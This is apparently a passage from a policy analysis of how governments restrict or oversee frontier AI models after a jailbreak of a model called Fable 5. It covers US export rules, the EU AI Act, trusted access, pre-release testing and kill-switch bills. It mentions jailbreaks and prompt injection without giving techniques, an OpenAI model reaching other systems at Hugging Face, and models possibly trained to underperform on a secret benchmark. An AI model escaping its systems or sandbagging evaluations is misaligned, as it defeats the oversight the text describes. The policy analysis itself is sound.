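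An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may also need permission if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

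The rule took effect on 19 November. It applies only to chips in foreign data centres, so it does not cover a model that runs in the United States. It also does not require Anthropic to get a licence before a foreigner uses Claude.

The rule could still affect access to models indirectly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns exporters to look beyond a data centre's immediate customers. A permitted customer might rent chips in Malaysia and use them to run a model for a Chinese company, which could count towards the limit. A US developer that serves Chinese companies from data centres abroad would have to consider this.

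BIS had previously advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", and WilmerHale regards the new rule as a significant departure from that guidance. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rental arrangements, which surprised lawyers who had advised clients otherwise. In June, the government likewise interpreted old rules as already covering remote use.

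It is doubtful that Congress gave BIS this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS supported the bill, but it had not become law by November. Critics of the June order reasonably ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because lawmakers sometimes propose a bill just to remove doubt.

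Even if a court upheld the chip rule, the government could not rely on that ruling alone to defend the June order. The chips in a Malaysian data centre left the United States, so BIS can attach conditions to how people use them. There was no equivalent export when a foreigner used Fable 5 on an American server.

The November rule also removed the Biden administration's control-list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS could still try to restrict particular weights with another is-informed letter, since § 744.22 is not limited to listed items. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), and may still change it.

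### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has a power designed specifically for models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used it in June.

The Commission can act when "necessary and appropriate". It can first demand documents and test the model itself, and it may hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. If its tests have raised serious and substantiated concerns, it can also limit its request to specific safety measures.

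A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act can be fined under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Commission normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to comment before requesting a measure, although it can skip this step in an emergency.

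If a jailbreak like Amazon's appeared today, the Commission would probably first check whether Anthropic had met its duties under the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to test them by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A narrow jailbreak that gave attackers no added ability to do harm would be a weak reason for a recall, but the case would be much stronger for a universal jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos 5, especially if the provider refused to fix it.

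The EU's power also matches the danger better than an export control does. A recall under the AI Act protects people in the EU by taking a risky model off the market there, whatever the nationality of its users. The June order restricted foreigners but left Americans legally free to use Fable 5, although an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. But the Commission can't withdraw a model from the rest of the world, and its process is slow if an attack is already under way, because it allows time for comments and dialogue.

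The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to have fined a provider under Article 101. Its powers are clearer than those the US used in June, but it is not yet known how the Commission would use them in an emergency.

### Earlier restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments had restricted an AI service before June 2026. Many of them acted against DeepSeek after its chatbot became popular in January 2025.

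| Place | Date | What happened | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | The digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek | Security and Chinese origin |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | The government banned it from official devices | Security; the government said that origin was not the reason |
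| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them in April | Data protection |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Data protection, because of transfers to China |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | The government banned it from the public administration | Security, because Chinese law can make companies cooperate with the state |

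Security and country of origin overlap as grounds for a ban. If a government worries that Chinese intelligence agencies are reading its officials' chats, its security concern depends on where the company is based. Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans, though only Taiwan openly gave the product's origin as a reason.

These governments were concerned about what DeepSeek might do with their citizens' data. None of them based its decision on a jailbreak, although DeepSeek's R1 model was very easy to jailbreak. Researchers at Cisco reported in January 2025 that it had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. In the case of Fable 5, US officials said in June 2026 that they were worried about how people might use the model.

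The DeepSeek measures were also much narrower than the June order. Most applied to government devices or to the official app, and people could still download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Running it locally would have addressed the main privacy concern, because the user's questions wouldn't go to DeepSeek, but it would have done nothing to prevent misuse.

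## What can governments and developers do short of withdrawing a model?

Measures milder than the June order, which would leave a model online, include limiting who can use its riskiest functions, testing it before release, and having the developer report flaws to officials after release. Members of Congress have also proposed laws that would still let officials shut down a model, but under written rules.

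### Limiting who can use the strongest functions

Trusted access means limiting a model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users. The largest example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners use Mythos to search important software for vulnerabilities. A June expansion was meant to increase the project from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

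OpenAI restricts access to some functions instead of the whole model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach the top level of OpenAI's scale of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. At launch, OpenAI said it planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

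Trusted access works mainly against jailbreaks. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, and vetted users have less need to. However, if a public version has the same weights as the restricted model, as Fable 5 does, its classifiers still have to withstand jailbreaks. Trusted access also does little against prompt injection, because a vetted bank's assistant can read an email containing malicious instructions as easily as any other assistant can.

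Every new partner is also another place where a password can leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the first known leak of Mythos Preview reportedly happened through a contractor's credentials on the day Anthropic announced the model.

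### Who gets onto the list

After the June order, the US government started approving users itself. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were good enough "to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were major US companies and government agencies listed in an annex to the letter. Axios adds that the Commerce Department had assessed the risk that the model would be diverted to people it had not approved.

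The letter approved employers instead of individuals, so it also covered the employers' foreign staff. This is probably safer than checking every user's nationality, because an employer knows more about its engineers than their passports show. But it relies on each employer to notice a dishonest employee, and it excludes skilled researchers who work independently.

Small organisations are also left without access. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Access alone may not help them much. A rural hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it can't fix the vulnerabilities a model finds there. It would benefit more if its suppliers had access and it had the staff to install their updates.

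The executive order also lets developers work with the government to choose trusted partners, but gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The worry is reasonable because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but there is no evidence that officials have excluded a partner for political reasons.

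The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for access based on what an organisation does. This would cost little. An excluded water company could then argue that it meets the criteria, whereas Lutnick reserved the right to change his list at any time.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for testing models before release. It has four main parts:

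- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
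- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The length of the review was a compromise. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft Trump rejected on 21 May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks the two versions are otherwise nearly the same. He says the industry still fears that a voluntary system will become mandatory.

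Thirty days should be enough to find many jailbreaks, since AISI found one in Fable 5 within hours. But the benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work, and the June dispute was about safeguards. The order also has no procedure for flaws found after release, like the one Amazon's researchers found.

A separate part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and companies that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop teams from duplicating scans, check that reported vulnerabilities are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. It can't fix a jailbreak, but every patch reduces what an attacker can do with a jailbroken model. Patches also protect people who have never used a frontier model, and they help against attacks that use open-weight models. The best measure of the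 clearinghouse's success would be the number of patches people install because of it, but there is no public count.

### What the government built by August

The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline of 1 August but has not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified, but the benchmark and the thresholds are classified. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes how officials went through the framework with several major tech companies on 4 August. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that those present could not photograph the document, so companies have had to rely on memory.

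Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from unnamed people at the briefings, whom Axios cites in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They reportedly asked companies to submit nearly finished models.

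The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to "you know what I mean". That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but a smaller developer could easily misjudge whether its model is covered. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the secrecy may give some companies a head start. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the document, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

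If the benchmark were public, developers could train their models to do badly on its questions, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but they don't apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of a review.

Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The exclusion may change little for now, since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them for testing. It would matter more if an American company released an open-weight model at the level of Mythos.

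It isn't publicly known which models have gone through the finished process, so there is no direct evidence on whether it finds flaws that developers miss. Axios reported that the government put one of OpenAI's models through a less formal version in June, and that the company said such reviews were not sustainable.

### Can the government do the testing?

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has tried to expand its access to models. In May, the department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as part of a wider effort that included CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic began working with government testers nearly two years ago.

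Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

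Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more money and attention. Either way, CAISI's failure to publish its findings is a problem. In June the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards. If CAISI publishes nothing, the public will probably have to rely on the developer's account in the next dispute too.

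The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. This would help catch technical errors, but the process wouldn't be fully independent, because several of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

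Some security specialists doubt that the voluntary approach can work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell says that the government isn't equipped to oversee frontier models on its own. He suggests a joint body funded by the developers and backed by a regulator's authority.

### Have developers kept their promises?

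When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, resources for joint research, and work on a common standard. These promises address the gap in the executive order because they cover safeguards and continue after release.

The public can check only some of these measures. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale, and the Frontier Model Forum later released its own version. Both are progress towards one part of a common standard. Anthropic also opened its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. But there is no public record of which jailbreaks it has reported to officials, how quickly it reported them, or how much computing power it has provided. Some secrecy is sensible because details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, but Anthropic could publish the number of notices and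 the average delay without revealing any technique.

Anthropic promised to notify officials "quickly" about "significant" jailbreaks, but it set no deadline and didn't say what counts as significant, so it has a lot of discretion over what to report and when.

Other developers have made promises that only partly overlap with these. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. An evaluator inside the company could see whether it is withholding a jailbreak report, but the commitment does not include a promise to tell the government about such reports.

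Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also signed an accord with the White House. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The controls should stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, so the accord would have been of limited use against a jailbreak like the one in the Fable 5 case.

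US federal law also has no general requirement to report such incidents, and the August framework did not include a process for reporting them publicly. Axios notes that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face either. Without reports from several companies, officials can't tell whether one developer's flaw is unusual.

### Bills that would create an emergency power

The June order stated no evidence, severity threshold or end date, and Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal. Three bills in the House of Representatives would write at least some of these missing safeguards into law, but none had passed by early December 2026.

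| Measure | Who decides | When the power applies | What protects the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | Commerce Secretary | When he sees an unacceptable risk of diversion | A court challenge on narrow grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | After a covered incident | A quick reconsideration, then a court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A high threshold for harm |
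| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Before release or after a substantial change | A deadline for the government |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary could order developers to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill has the most detailed appeal process of the three. In PolicyRisk's summary, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary has five days to answer, and the company can then go to court. Ignoring an emergency order could cost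 up to $20 million a day.

Under that timetable, Anthropic could have filed its objection by Sunday 14 June and had an answer by Friday 19 June, a week before Lutnick first eased the real order. But the Secretary might not have been able to act, because the power applies after a covered incident and no attack using Amazon's technique is known. A law meant for jailbreaks would have to let officials act on good evidence of danger, before there are victims.

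The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by licensed independent verifiers. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

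Amazon's finding would fall far short of this threshold if Anthropic described it correctly. If the technique did unlock all of Mythos 5's capabilities, an attack on hospitals or the power grid might meet the threshold, though officials would still have to show that the danger was imminent. The financial limit may also have a gap, because a theft of bank records could cost billions without damaging property. A statute could instead refer to a severity scale such as Anthropic's draft, as long as someone other than the developer assigns the score.

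Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

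### Would a legal process be too slow?

In June, officials acted about a day after Amazon's warning. A hearing before every order could take weeks, and an attacker could use the technique during that time.

The law can allow officials to act first and justify the action soon afterwards. Temporary restraining orders in US courts already work this way. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An order against Fable 5 on those terms would have expired on 26 June unless the government had shown a judge why it should continue.

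A company can't appeal effectively if it doesn't know which evidence to answer, and Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence. The government could usually share the prompts and the model's answers without revealing any secrets, since the developer needs them to fix the flaw anyway. If the government also had intelligence about who was using the technique, a judge could examine that in private.

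TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that the products of companies that depend on a model would stop working after a shutdown order. A law could limit this disruption by requiring officials to try the narrowest effective measure first. For Fable 5, that might have been an order to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. This would have made work harder for programmers but hardly affected people using the model to translate documents.

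### Would it become a licence to release models?

Gottheimer's bill comes close to general licensing for the most capable models, because developers couldn't release them until the NSA had reviewed them or the deadline for review had passed. Gottheimer says the aim is to deploy AI safely, not "stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5). He also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to review the models.

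His deadline would prevent endless delay, but if the NSA had too many models to review, a dangerous one could go on sale because time ran out. Reviews could also delay repairs. Anthropic trained its new classifier in about two weeks, and if that counted as a substantial modification, the review could take longer than the repair. The regulations would need an exception for changes that only strengthen a safeguard.

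An emergency power is narrower on paper, but developers may still ask permission before every release for fear that it will be used. Kessler's warning to developers who ignore the voluntary scheme suggests that this has already begun. A high published threshold for using the power would weaken the threat, because companies could release ordinary models without worrying about an order.

In its 30 June post, Anthropic itself called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to frontier developers. This is partly self-interest, since equal rules would also bind its competitors, but a company that has lost its main product overnight also has good reason to prefer a predictable process.

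The bills' prospects depend on the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after November's elections. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.
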